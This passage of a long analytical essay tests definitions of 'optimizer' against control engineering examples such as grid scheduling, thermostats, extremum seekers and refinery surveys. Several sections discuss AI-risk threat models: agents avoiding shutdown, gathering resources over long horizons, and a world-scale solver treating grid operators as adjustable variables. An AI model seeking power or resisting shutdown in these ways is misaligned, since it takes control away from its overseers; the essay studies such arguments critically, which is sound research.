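With five units, there are 31 ways to have at least one running, so a 24-hour schedule has 31²⁴ possibilities, or about 6 × 10³⁵. Solvers handle this with a method called branch and bound. The solver first allows units to be partly on, which turns the problem into a linear program. No real schedule can cost less than the solution to that program. The solver then picks a unit that came out partly on and splits the problem into two branches, one with the unit off and one with it on. If the lowest possible cost in a branch is higher than the cost of a schedule the solver has already found, it discards that branch.

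Unit commitment clearly involves search, and operators fire boilers and run turbines according to the schedules it produces. The solver by itself is an optimizer in Skalse's first sense, and the system it forms with the operators and power stations is an optimizer in both senses.

| System | Variables | Actions | Objective | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery's linear-program solver | Batches of bread and cakes | Return two numbers | Highest profit | One day |
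| SAT solver | Yes-or-no values in a formula | Return an assignment | Satisfy every condition | None, unless the formula describes events over time |
| EEVDF | Lag, eligibility and slice of each task | Choose the next task | Earliest virtual deadline among eligible tasks | One slice, from 0.1 to 100 milliseconds |
| Unit commitment | Which units run, and at what output | Set the schedule for each unit | Lowest cost of meeting forecast demand | Usually 24 or 48 hours, up to a week |

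How much a system searches is different from how much of the world its task involves. A SAT solver may work for days on a formula that refers to nothing outside itself. The EEVDF scheduler does very little searching, but it immediately affects what a computer does.

### Two meanings of horizon

"Horizon" can mean how far into the future the objective extends, or how far ahead a device looks while running. The two can be very different, as with a water tank whose pump has no limits.

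The level is x above its target, the pump changes it by u each minute, and x⁺ = x + u. Suppose that the designer wants the lowest possible sum of x² + u² over every future minute, without end. Doubling the starting level doubles every later level and pump movement, which makes the total cost four times as large. So the lowest total has the form P·x² for some number P. It must equal the cost of this minute plus the lowest total from the next level:

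P·x² = minimum over u of [x² + u² + P·(x + u)²]

The best u is where the slope is zero, at u = −P·x/(1 + P). Substituting this into the equation gives

P = 1 + P/(1 + P)

which simplifies to P² − P − 1 = 0. The positive solution is P ≈ 1.618, and the optimal rule is

u = −0.618x

The finished controller multiplies the level by a fixed number. It contains no model of the tank and makes no forecast at run time, yet it is exactly optimal for an objective with an infinite horizon.

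The distant future hardly matters here, even in the objective. The error shrinks each minute to 38.2 per cent of its previous value, so less than 1 per cent remains after five minutes. Planning more than a few minutes ahead therefore barely changed the predictive controller's first move.

How long a system runs does not determine how far ahead it looks. An operator might solve the unit-commitment problem every day for thirty years, but each run counts costs only for the next day or two, so no run would select an improvement that took two months to pay for itself. Looking further ahead does not always help much with the system's task, either. *A WECC-based Model for Simulating Two-stage Market Clearing with High-temporal-resolution* (2023) simulates a year of electricity trading with 2,403 generation assets in the western American grid. In the simulation, costs fell by at most 0.12 per cent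 when the program that adjusts the assets' output every five minutes looked further ahead.

### When gathering resources pays

Writers on AI risk care about horizon because gathering resources usually costs something now and pays off later. Suppose that an action costs 10 now and, after a delay of 5 steps, returns 1 per step. By step H (from step 5 onwards) it has returned H − 5, so the net gain is H − 15:

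| Horizon in steps | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net gain | −10 | −5 | 0 | 5 | 85 |

The action yields a net gain only if the horizon exceeds 15 steps, so even a perfect search with a shorter horizon would reject it. With a longer horizon, the action is worthwhile for almost any objective that the returns can serve, such as baking bread or tidying a house.

Many mathematical models use a discount factor γ instead of a cut-off. They multiply the value of anything that happens t steps from now by γᵗ, so later events count for less. The returns in the example are then worth γ⁶/(1 − γ), which exceeds the cost when γ is above about 0.934.

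*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) similarly defines power relative to a discount rate, γ. Roughly, a situation gives an agent more power if the agent could do better from there on average across many possible goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that the same action can count as power-seeking at one rate and not at another. If γ is 0, the most power-seeking actions in some simple environments are those that lead to the most options at the next step. If γ is exactly 1, an agent can't expect any action to increase its power, because a perfectly patient agent loses nothing by waiting and moving early can't gain it options it didn't already have. Staying put is then as good as any other action, though the agent can still lose options by moving.

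The mathematical results give more support to the claim that agents avoid shutdown than to the claim that they gather resources. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a critical review of this work, explains that agents maximizing long-run average reward tend to avoid states they can never leave, such as being switched off. The further claim that agents with a discount factor γ near 1 would accumulate resources at the expense of others is a conjecture that its proposers offered with little argument.

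A long horizon also matters only if the system has suitable actions available. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that results of this kind are more likely to predict how artificial agents behave if they have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. The tank controller with the endless objective has no such opportunities, because it can only pump water.

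### The reach definition

The reach definition requires an objective about the outside world with both a wide scope and a long horizon. Scope includes the available actions as well as the variables in the objective, so a program that scores the whole world economy but can only switch a lamp on and off has little reach.

Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* includes a similar idea, which he calls scale, among six traits of goal-directed systems. A system has this trait if its choices respond to effects over large distances and long times. The other traits are self-awareness, planning, choosing by consequences, internal unity and flexibility. Ngo thinks a calculator probably has none of the six, while a satellite navigator chooses by consequences to a limited extent, because it sends drivers around traffic. He also criticizes the search definition for putting local optimizers, such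 as gradient descent, in the same class as planners, such as people. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), by Ngo and two colleagues, describes "broadly-scoped goals" as those that apply to long timeframes, large scales, many kinds of task or unprecedented situations.

A very strong solver is a useful test of the definition. In a comment on Skalse's post, a reader, apparently the AI researcher Rohin Shah, imagined writing the dynamics of the world as a logical formula, then using a SAT solver to find actions that would achieve some goal. Programmers already do this for small, simplified worlds. Their formula describes the starting state, the possible actions at each step, their effects and the goal. They have the solver search for a plan of one step, then two, and so on, until it finds one.

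The solver could be the same program that selected Ann and Cara as dinner guests. It has almost no reach when solving the dinner formula, but would have a great deal when solving a formula for the whole world. Reach therefore depends on both the solver and its problem, so we can learn little about reach from a list of the solvers engineers have installed unless it also records what they use them for.

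Another commenter asked whether the solver would still count as an optimizer in the second sense if it found plans but didn't carry them out. Shah leaned towards no. Under the reach definition, the solver still counts, because its objective and the actions it compares concern the outside world, even if people have to perform those actions. This is the better answer if Armstrong and Wentworth are right that a plan can be dangerous no matter who carries it out.

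The number of variables the solver may change also matters. Engineers usually ask for *partial* optimization, in which a solver adjusts some variables and takes the rest as given. The basic unit-commitment problem, for example, takes demand as given. If the solver could also choose demand while still minimizing cost, the best schedule would cut off every customer and burn no fuel. Markets that allow demand to vary avoid this by treating what customers offer to pay as a negative cost. A *total* optimizer would treat everything in its model as adjustable, perhaps including fuel prices, market rules and the people who run the grid. It could use the same search algorithm and cost formula as a partial optimizer, so the search definition would not distinguish between them.

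The step-by-step method above stops at the first plan that works, so giving a far-reaching solver a goal it can complete might limit it, but only if some modest plan is good enough. If the goal is to cure a disease with a 99.99 per cent chance of success, every qualifying plan may involve gathering enormous resources to guard against accidents. Bostrom's imaginary software also needed only a sufficiently high chance of finding a solution, and acquiring computers was a way to get it.

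### How wide is wide, and how long is long?

One objection to the reach definition is that "wide" and "long" are matters of degree, as Ngo says of his own six traits. Unit commitment covers a large power system and affects everyone who uses it, but it normally plans only a day or two ahead. Whether it meets the definition depends on the thresholds chosen for each.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". They expect that testing would probably fail to reveal such agents' dangerous tendencies, so their rule would apply before anyone had seen an agent misbehave. To enforce the rule, a regulator would need someone to define what counts as long-term.

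The payback example suggests a less arbitrary threshold than a fixed number of days. A horizon is long for a system if gathering resources, using the actions available to it, can yield a net benefit within that time. A new power station takes years to build and pay for itself, so a program with a 48-hour horizon would never choose to build one, even if an engineer added that option. Renting more computers might pay for itself within an hour. So 48 hours is short for the grid scheduler but long for a program that can buy computing time, and a regulator would have to reconsider the threshold whenever a system gained new actions.

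By this standard, ordinary unit commitment doesn't meet the reach definition, despite its large scope, and EEVDF is even further from meeting it. A solver with a formula for the world economy and a goal fifty years away would meet it easily. The threshold is blurry, but many systems are far from it.

Actions planned over short horizons can still add up to large effects. Ngo points out that humans took over the world without anyone having to plan centuries ahead. Many people each made a slightly better tool or explored a little further. None of them would individually count as an optimizer under a definition that required a horizon of centuries.

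An engineer can read a solver's scope and horizon from its problem statement, but a trained network may learn a goal that extends beyond its training tasks. Ngo thinks this is likely for highly capable AI, and he compares it with human ambition. People now try to influence the whole world, sometimes over centuries, although evolution never significantly favoured those who cared about events so far away.

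## Adaptivity: coping with change and with new goals

A device with a small scope and a short horizon can still cope well with change, and people sometimes call it an optimizer for that reason. But "adaptive" covers three different abilities:

- correcting a disturbance, such as an open window
- retuning when the plant itself changes, for example when someone installs a stronger heater
- serving a new goal without redesign, such as a low heating bill instead of a steady 20 degrees

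Ordinary feedback is enough to correct a disturbance. The integral controller brought the room back to 20 degrees with the window open, using the same rule and gain as before. The adaptation definition is stricter, because it concerns what a device would do if its actions had different effects.

### Controllers that retune themselves

Suppose that a heat pump can warm or cool a room. With the pump off, the room settles at 15 degrees. The control signal u can be anything from −5 to 5, and the room settles at

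T = 15 + g·u

where g is the strength of the pump. The integral controller from earlier, with a target of 20 and a gain of 0.25, again halves the error at each step if g is 2. If someone then installs a pump four times as strong, the effect is the same as quadrupling the gain, and the room jumps between 15 and 25 degrees forever.

A self-tuning regulator estimates the plant as it runs and recalculates its own gain. Here its designer might supply the formula 0.5/g, which halves the error at each step for any pump. When the regulator raises u from 0 to 1.25, the room warms by 10 degrees instead of the 2.5 it would have warmed with the old pump. The regulator estimates g as 10/1.25 = 8 and cuts its gain to 0.5/8 = 0.0625. The error then shrinks from 5 degrees to 2.5 and then to 1.25.

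One pair of readings can mislead a regulator. If the weather had warmed the room by 2 degrees between them, the estimate of g would have been 9.6. Practical designs therefore fit a model to many recent measurements. They also need u to vary, because once the room settles and u stops changing, new measurements contain no information about the pump.

An extremum seeker has no model of the plant. It adjusts a setting u to minimize or maximize a measured quantity J, without a formula for how J depends on u:

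1. It adds a small oscillation, a·sin ωt, to the setting.
2. It measures J, which now oscillates too. If the slope of J at u is J′, the measurement is roughly J(u) + J′·a·sin ωt.
3. It multiplies the measurement by a·sin ωt and averages over a full cycle. The constant J(u) contributes nothing, because the sine is negative as often as it is positive. The square of a sine averages one half, so the result is J′·a²/2.
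4. It moves u against the slope to make J smaller, or along the slope to make J larger.

*Small-Gain Analysis of Robust Event-Triggered Extremum Seeking for Scalar Maps* (2026) works through the algebra for a quadratic J, where the average in step 3 is exact if u stays constant during the cycle.

According to *An adaptive and energy-maximizing control of wave energy converters using extremum-seeking approach* (2020), the engineer Maurice Leblanc first applied extremum seeking in 1922, to maximize the power passing from an overhead line to a tram. *Extremum Seeking Control* (2026), a review of the field, reports that his scheme combined an oscillation with an integrator, as modern versions do.

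### A heater with reversed wiring

Suppose an electrician swaps two wires, so that g changes from 2 to −2 and a signal for heat cools the room. A thermostat that calls for full heat whenever the room is cold will now cool the room to 5 degrees and keep calling for heat. The integral controller reaches the same state more gradually.

An extremum seeker can recover if its objective is the squared error, (T − 20)². To keep the arithmetic simple, let it alternate between two trial settings, 0.5 above u and 0.5 below, instead of following a smooth wave. At u = 0, the upper trial leaves the room at 14 degrees, with a squared error of 36. The lower trial leaves it at 16 degrees, with a squared error of 16. The trials are 1 apart, so the slope is 20, and lower settings are better. If the seeker moves u by 0.05 times the slope, the next u is −1. The table gives the temperatures that follow (for the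 extremum seeker, the midpoint between its two trials):

| Step | Integral controller, correct wiring | Integral controller, reversed wiring | Extremum seeker, reversed wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 17 |
| 2 | 18.8 | 8.8 | 18.2 |
| 3 | 19.4 | 5 (the pump's limit) | 18.9 |

The slope of the squared error is −2g·e, where e is the error, so the direction that reduces it depends on the signs of both g and e. The integral controller measures e, but its fixed gain is correct only if g is positive. Swapping the wires makes g negative, and the controller then increases the squared error instead of reducing it. The extremum seeker measures the whole slope, which includes the sign of g. Its designer still has to supply one sign by specifying that lower scores are better.

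Recovery depends on several conditions:

- Some available setting must reach the target. If the reversed pump could only cool or stay off, the best setting on a cold day would be off, and the room would stay at 15 degrees.
- The room must settle between trials. If each result arrived one trial late, the seeker would match the upper setting with the lower setting's result and move the wrong way.
- The oscillation must be large enough to show above the sensor's noise, and the weather must not rise and fall in time with it.
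- The objective must slope towards the target from wherever the seeker starts. If the score has several dips, the seeker may settle in the wrong one.
- The thermometer must read correctly, since the seeker minimizes the error it measures.

The method is also slow. Each step needs two trials, so if the room takes an hour to settle, the three steps in the table take six hours. The trials continue after that, and the room keeps swinging between 19 and 21 degrees. *Lie Bracket Approximation-Based Extremum Seeking with Vanishing Input Oscillations* (2020) identifies this oscillation as a weakness of the traditional method and proposes a version in which it dies away.

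A self-tuning regulator can also recover if its formula accepts a negative estimate of g. But if it blends old measurements with new ones, its estimate may pass through zero as it moves from 2 to −2. When the estimate is 0.1, the formula 0.5/g gives a gain of 5, twenty times the normal gain.

Engineers call this the problem of unknown control direction. *Extremum Seeking for Linear Time-Varying Systems with Unknown Control Directions* (2024) describes it as especially challenging, because a standard mathematical tool for designing stable controllers doesn't cover it. A control law in *Extremum Seeking Nonlinear Regulator with Concurrent Uncertainties in Exosystems and Control Directions* (2023) handles it with a term of the form cos(ωt + k·e²). The k·e² part speeds up the oscillation while the error grows and slows it down while the error shrinks. The input therefore spends more time pushing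 in whichever direction reduces the error, and the designer doesn't need to know which direction that is.

### The adaptation definition

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe is the right size to stop the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

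Their main example is a mouse on ice. The mouse starts on the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten, and the mouse slips and goes the opposite way one time in four, so choosing right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time. The equivalent of reversed wiring would be ice that sent the mouse the wrong way three times in four. Choosing right would then succeed only 30 per cent of the time, and a mouse that had learned of the change would choose left.

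Another experiment identifies the mouse's goal. Researchers could arrange for the cheese to arrive wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stopped responding to changes in the ice, its position must have mattered to it only as a way of reaching the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm and prove that it finds the right decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to each change.

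An existing thermostat fails the test. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a heater that has started to cool the room. But designers who knew about the heater would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning similarly. Training in a different environment would produce a different policy, but the finished policy is usually frozen and does not adapt. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

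This is a reasonable way to trace where a device's apparent purpose comes from, but it makes the definition useless for counting optimizers in engineering. A bottle cap together with its designer would also meet the definition, since the designer would have made a different cap for a different bottle. The same is true of nearly every competently designed product. The argument from engineering is about what machines contain, so the definition has to apply to the finished device.

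Applied that way, the adaptivity criterion disagrees with the search definition in both directions. The predictive controller for the water tank searches, but it uses a fixed model. If someone reversed its pump, it would respond to water 1 centimetre too high by calling for a change of −0.5, which would raise the level to 1.5 centimetres, and then to 2.25, because the solver would still be finding the best move for the original pump. The extremum seeker would recover, although it has no model and tries its settings only on the real plant.

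### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Other researchers start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two ways of describing a system. A device description maps inputs to outputs, such as "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating". An agent description gives a goal, such as keeping the temperature close to the setting, and predicts that the system will do whatever serves that goal. An observer starts by giving the two kinds of description equal probability, then updates on the system's behaviour with Bayes' rule. In one version, each extra bit of length halves a description's starting weight.

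Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge", because a mechanical description and a goal-based one are both short and both predict what it does. If each took 10 bits, the probability that the thermostat is an agent would be 50 per cent, but if the goal-based description took three bits more, the probability would fall to 11 per cent. The answer depends heavily on the language the observer uses. AlphaGo's policy network is a clearer case. A mechanical description needs a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short, so the network looks like an agent even when it plays without a search. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds.

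*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) calculates a score instead of a probability. The score measures how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. Because a system may pursue a goal badly, the method considers every level of competence and uses the one that best fits the system's choices.

If a thermostat always chooses whichever setting, on or off, brings the room closer to its target, we can predict each choice from the goal with certainty, while a random guess would be right half the time. The score is log 1 − log ½ = log 2, or about 0.69 per choice, which is the maximum for two options. If a sticking switch makes the thermostat choose wrongly one time in five, the score falls to 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues obtain the same figures for a mouse that chooses between left and right. A bottle cap has only one option, so it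 scores log 1 = 0.

The score also depends on how demanding the goal is. In one experiment, widening the target area in a small grid from one square to two cut the best policy's score from 37.8 to 21.4, because more policies do well at an easier goal. For the same reason, a thermostat would score low for keeping a room between 5 and 35 degrees.

The reversed heater exposes a weakness in both methods. With the wires swapped, the thermostat makes the worst choice every time, but it still scores 0.69, because its choices are always the opposite of those the goal favours and are therefore perfectly predictable. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a user could give such systems a negative score. The formula that Orseau and colleagues use in their experiments has the same weakness when there are only two choices, because it averages over every error rate from 0 to 100 per cent,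 and a rate of 100 per cent fits the reversed thermostat.

Both methods judge a system by its behavior under the conditions in which it was observed. Kenton and colleagues raise this objection to Orseau's method. An observer could fix this by combining observations from equal periods under each wiring. The thermostat would then be right half the time and score zero, while a controller that recovered quickly would keep most of its score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest testing under changed conditions but leave it to future work.

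### Retargeting

Unlike these tests, retargeting gives the system a new goal. The test is whether a small change to a device would make it pursue a different goal competently.

A thermostat would easily pass a test that only counted goals. A dial marked in half degrees from 5 to 30 offers 51 targets, and finer marks could offer 501 without making the thermostat more capable. Every setting calls for the same behaviour, which is to heat below one threshold and stop above another. A useful test has to state which goals the device should be able to serve, and those goals should require different behaviour.

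A predictive controller can be given a wider range of goals through its cost function. The tank's owner could add a penalty for pumping when electricity is expensive, and the solver would fill the tank ahead of those hours without anyone writing a rule for it. A controller that uses a precomputed table would need a new table. But the goals have to concern quantities in the predictive controller's model. The solver can't keep the water warm if the model leaves out temperature. A solver made for quadratic costs may also fail on a cost function with many local minima.

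A chess engine that searches can use any score for chess positions. If a programmer reverses the score for winning, the engine plays to get checkmated, and if the programmer rewards moving the king to the far side of the board, it plays for that instead. The code that generates and compares moves can stay the same, although opening books and shortcuts tuned for ordinary chess may become useless or harmful. The engine would still need new rules to play draughts. Leela Chess Zero's trained network is harder to give a new goal when it plays without search, because researchers have not found a comparable score in it to edit.

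An extremum seeker accepts any score that a meter can supply. If someone connected it to an electricity meter instead of a thermometer, it would learn to turn the heat pump off. So it can serve very different goals, but only through one control signal.

Kenton and colleagues doubt that retargeting can identify which part of a system is the agent, because changing almost any part changes the outcome. For example, cutting off a boiler's fuel also changes the temperature at which the room settles. A tester therefore has to specify which part may change. In the predictive controller, the cost function is an obvious choice, because an engineer can replace it without changing the model or the solver.

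A device can pass this test but not meet the adaptation definition, or the reverse. The tank's predictive controller accepts new objective functions but fails when someone reverses the pump. A self-tuning regulator can cope with a reversed pump, but the only new goal its user can give it is a different target temperature.

### Which changes to test

Adaptivity comes in degrees, although the adaptation definition sounds like a yes-or-no test, and the ranking of two devices can depend on which changes a tester tries. Each step multiplies the integral controller's error by 1 − 0.25g and the extremum seeker's by 1 − 0.1g². The error shrinks only if that factor lies between −1 and 1, so the integral controller works for any g between 0 and 8, while the extremum seeker works for any g between about −4.5 and 4.5, except 0. Only the extremum seeker reaches the target when g is −2, and only the integral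 controller does when g is 6, so neither is more adaptive in general.

The answer also depends on how the tester describes the device. If the tester treats the integral controller's rule as its policy, the controller doesn't adapt, because the rule never changes. But the tester could treat the power at which the pump settles each day as a single decision. That power is 2.5 if g is 2 and 1.25 if g is 4, and each is exactly right for its pump. Then the controller does adapt to a stronger pump, though not to a reversed one. Kenton and colleagues accept that whether something counts as a decision depends on which other variables the model includes.

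MacDermott and colleagues point out that a researcher can draw the mouse example with or without separate variables for how the ice and the cheese behave. Both diagrams describe the same situation, but the algorithm finds an agent in only one of them. They prefer a graded score that doesn't need those variables. But this score also depends on a choice, namely what the system's goal may refer to. If the goal may refer to the system's own actions, any system without randomness gets the maximum score.

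Requiring adaptation to a wide enough range of changes will exclude simple controllers. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) cites a proof by Richens and Everitt that an agent able to adapt to a sufficiently wide range of changes must have learned a model of cause and effect in its environment. The extremum seeker doesn't need such a model because it only has to follow a single slope. The adaptation definition therefore needs to specify which changes a system must adapt to and how quickly. Simple circuits that follow a 1922 design will qualify if the only requirement is recovery from reversed wiring. Requiring recovery from every possible change will exclude even people, because they can't respond to changes they can't detect.

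## What engineered systems contain

The second premise of the argument from engineering is about what engineers have built. Some of the best records come from the process industries, such as oil refining, chemicals and papermaking, where companies have counted their controllers and researchers have surveyed the engineers who work on them.

### What control engineers think of PID and MPC

In March 2018 the industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control surveyed its members about 16 kinds of control technology. These included PID, which corrects errors by a fixed formula, and MPC, which searches for a good short plan before each move. Members rated the impact of each so far as high in several sectors, high in one sector, medium, low or absent, and then predicted its future impact.

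| Technology | High impact so far | Low or none so far | High impact expected | Low or none expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 91% | 0% | 78% | 6% |
| MPC | 62% | 11% | 85% | 2% |
| Adaptive control | 18% | 38% | 44% | 17% |

*Industry Engagement with Control Research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports that 66 of the committee's 77 members answered. About half of them (34) had worked in the process industries, 14 in aerospace and 10 in the car industry. The committee's members were split almost evenly between companies and universities, according to *IFAC Industry Committee* (Samad, 2018). The federation (IFAC) describes the forecast as looking five years ahead, but Samad and colleagues give ten years in their text and five in their table heading.

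These percentages measure opinions about usefulness. They don't show how many machines contain each kind of controller, and one machine can contain both. The respondents also belonged to a committee that exists partly to promote the use of control research. Still, they had little reason to favour PID, which the survey included only as a benchmark for more advanced methods, and nearly all of them rated its impact as high.

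In each industry group, 59 to 64 per cent of respondents rated the impact of MPC as high. Opinions of adaptive control, which adjusts its own settings as the plant changes, varied much more between industries. About 30 per cent of respondents with aerospace or car experience rated its impact as high, compared with 9 per cent of those from the process industries.

In a 2024 conference paper, *Give us PID controllers and we can control the world*, Hägglund and Guzmán wrote that PID covers more than 90 per cent of industrial control solutions. They did not conduct a new survey, so their figure is weak evidence that the proportion has stayed the same.

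### Where the 97 per cent figure comes from

Writers on control often say that about 97 per cent of industrial controllers are PID controllers. The figure comes from a 2000 survey by Honeywell, a maker of control systems. Desborough and Miller, in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, report that it covered 11,600 regulatory controllers at 18 sites. A regulatory controller works at the lowest layer of a plant's control system, where it typically holds one flow, level, pressure or temperature at a set value.

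At the average site, 97.3 per cent of these controllers used PID, 1.7 per cent used some other feedback rule, and 1 per cent used no feedback. Sites differed little, and even near the bottom of the range about 95 per cent of controllers used PID.

The figure is therefore sound for the population it describes, but that population excludes most of the places where an engineer would put a search. MPC usually sits above the regulatory controllers and sends them their target values (setpoints), so few, if any, of the other 3 per cent are MPC. The survey also didn't cover cars, aircraft, telephones or ordinary software.

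Desborough and Miller also estimate that the continuous process industries had about three million regulatory controllers, compared with two to three thousand MPC applications worldwide, a ratio of at least a thousand to one. The estimate is about 25 years old, and the MPC market was then growing by roughly 18 per cent a year.

In a separate sample of 26,000 PID controllers, 36 per cent weren't controlling anything for more than 30 per cent of the recorded time, because an operator had switched them to manual or their output was stuck at a limit. These were classed as "open loop". Some had a good reason to be off, such as a valve controller needed only when the plant starts up. Only 32 per cent of the sample performed acceptably or better.

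MPC had similar problems. As many as 30 per cent of MPC controllers were out of use, and operators had restricted a similar number of others so tightly that those controllers could adjust almost nothing. Counting installed controllers of either kind therefore overstates how many are controlling a plant at any moment.

### One refinery, level by level

A refinery combines controllers that search with controllers that don't. It typically has between 500 and 5,000 regulatory loops, one of which might control a furnace that heats crude oil before distillation. A PID controller measures the oil's temperature as it leaves the furnace and adjusts the fuel valve to keep the oil at 360 degrees, but it cannot determine whether 360 is a good temperature.

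An MPC controller at the next level might choose that setpoint, along with dozens of others for the same distillation unit. Desborough and Miller say that companies use commercial MPC almost entirely to push a plant towards its limits, because a plant usually makes the most money there.

For example, suppose the furnace must never exceed 370 degrees, and each extra degree lets the unit process two more tonnes of oil an hour. If the temperature wanders by 6 degrees either way, the operators have to keep the average at 364. If better control reduces the variation to 1 degree, they can raise the average to 369 and process 10 more tonnes an hour. The steadier temperature is profitable mainly because it allows them to run closer to the limit.

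In a 2011 review of control in the process industries, Craig, Aldrich and colleagues draw the same distinction. They say that the main benefit of PID is technical, while a large economic benefit usually requires something that optimizes the setpoints. They report one major vendor's claim that advanced control raised throughput by 3 to 5 per cent and cut fuel use by a similar amount. The vendor sells such systems, so it has an interest in reporting large gains.

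Some plants add a program called a real-time optimizer above MPC. It contains a large model of the plant in its settled state, searches for the most profitable way to run the plant, and passes the results to MPC as targets. It may run every few hours, because the plant needs time to settle after each change.

A planning program decides which crude oils to buy and how much of each product to make. A scheduling program decides when each tank should feed each unit. *Refinery production scheduling toward Industry 4.0* describes how oil companies moved from linear programs for planning to mixed-integer programs for scheduling. Mixed-integer programs can also handle yes-or-no choices. Petrobras in Brazil and OMV in Austria built their own scheduling systems.

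These plans usually aren't sent directly to the controllers. In a lecture for Honeywell, Lu describes plantwide planning as open loop, so it doesn't correct itself when the plant departs from the plan. People have to compare the two and decide what to change.

| Level | What it decides | Typical interval | Does it search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID loops | Valve positions | A second or less | No |
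| MPC | Setpoints for the loops in one unit | About a minute | Yes |
| Real-time optimizer | Targets for a large part of the plant | Hours | Yes |
| Scheduling and planning | Use of tanks and units, purchases, products | Days to months | Yes |
| People | Limits, priorities and whether to follow the plan | Any time | Yes, often informally |

People also intervene at the lower levels. According to Desborough and Miller, operators make hundreds of interventions in a shift. They change setpoints, switch controllers to manual, and alter the limits and cost figures that MPC uses.

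A refinery can also operate without a real-time optimizer. Digital Refining reports that advanced process control is the highest automatic level at Total's refinery in Leuna, Germany. Planners, operators and process engineers there do the search that a program performs elsewhere. They choose the operating scenario together because they want a broader optimization than any real-time optimizer could provide.

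### The answer depends on what one counts

At Mitsubishi Chemical's Mizushima plant in Japan, the number of control systems depends greatly on what is counted. Kano and Ogawa, in *The State of the Art in Advanced Chemical Process Control in Japan*, list 5,006 PID loops there across 24 production units. The plant also has more than 500 applications of older advanced methods, such as letting a second controller take over when a limit is near, and 56 applications of MPC, two of which use nonlinear models.

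If each application counts as one device, MPC makes up about 1 per cent of the total. If the whole plant counts as one engineered system, that system contains search. The 56 MPC applications average more than two per production unit, but Kano and Ogawa don't say how they are distributed, so the share of units with at least one could be anywhere from small to complete.

In a 2009 survey of Japanese companies, 16 of the 19 that answered the question about linear MPC said they used it at least sometimes.

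Controllers can also be weighted by their influence. In a hypothetical plant with 1,000 PID loops and ten MPC controllers that each set the targets of 40 different loops, only 1 per cent of the controllers would search, but they would set the targets for 40 per cent of the loops. Someone who inspected the loops one at a time would find a fixed formula in each and could easily miss that a search had chosen many of the targets.

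Adaptive controllers are far less common. Only two of the 19 companies used self-tuning PID, and neither had made it standard. Kano and Ogawa say engineers and operators vaguely distrust it as a black box. They also say it works no better than simpler methods, such as preparing several sets of gains in advance and switching between them as conditions change. Hägglund and Guzmán likewise describe adaptive control as rare in industry, and say early versions were fragile and hard for operators to work with.

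### Why so many loops use a fixed rule

One explanation is that a fixed rule is often nearly as good as anything else. Hägglund and Guzmán cite a comparison of PID with linear controllers of any complexity on 124 simulated processes. All the controllers had to tolerate some inaccuracy in the model, and researchers measured the error that built up after a sudden disturbance. The complex controllers never reduced this error by more than 50 per cent on any process. Halving an error can still be valuable, so PID is "close to optimal" only in a loose sense.

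*On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025) reports a similar pattern in simulation. MPC with built-in limits performed best, but PID with protection against windup also did well and had only three parameters to tune.

Cost is another explanation. MPC needs a model of how each output responds to each input, and Desborough and Miller put the engineering cost at $250 to $1,000 per input-output pair. A unit with 10 inputs and 20 outputs has up to 200 pairs, and modelling all 200 would cost $50,000 to $200,000, excluding software. Far fewer than 1 per cent of the processes under regulatory control had a model. Every industrial control system comes with PID already programmed, and using another feedback rule instead could take up to a hundred times the effort.

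Models also go out of date. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) calls modelling the main bottleneck to wider use of model-based control and real-time optimization, partly because someone has to maintain the models as the plant changes. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues argue in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* that many companies need better algorithms less than they need software that a small workforce can use.

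Regulation and hardware also affect which controllers are used. Samad and colleagues say that airliners still fly with PID loops whose gains change with flight conditions, at least partly because certifying a new kind of controller takes so long. Some digital thermostats still had 8-bit processors in 2012, which would leave little room for a solver.

These explanations affect the argument from engineering differently. If PID is nearly optimal for a loop, a good solution to that problem doesn't need search. But if an airline's supplier avoids search because certification is slow, or a factory avoids it because models are expensive, a better solution might still contain search.

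Even the fixed rules depend on a search, because someone has to choose their gains. At a Japanese chemical plant with 190 loops, engineers retuned 112 of them in 12 days and cut the variation in the controlled quantities by an average of 37 per cent. In Kano and Ogawa's experience, rules of thumb plus trial and error are enough to tune about 80 per cent of loops. The engineers tried out the alternatives, and the finished controllers stored only the chosen gains.

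### Bridges, vaccines and brakes

Many successful products contain no controller. An ordinary bridge carries traffic because its parts are strong and stiff enough. It doesn't measure the load or choose a response.

A vaccine doesn't contain a controller, although it works by provoking something that resembles a search. After vaccination, some of the body's B cells, which make antibodies, mutate their antibody genes, and cells whose antibodies bind better to the target are more likely to survive and multiply. The system therefore includes an optimizer, supplied by evolution, only if we count the body's response as well as the contents of the vial.

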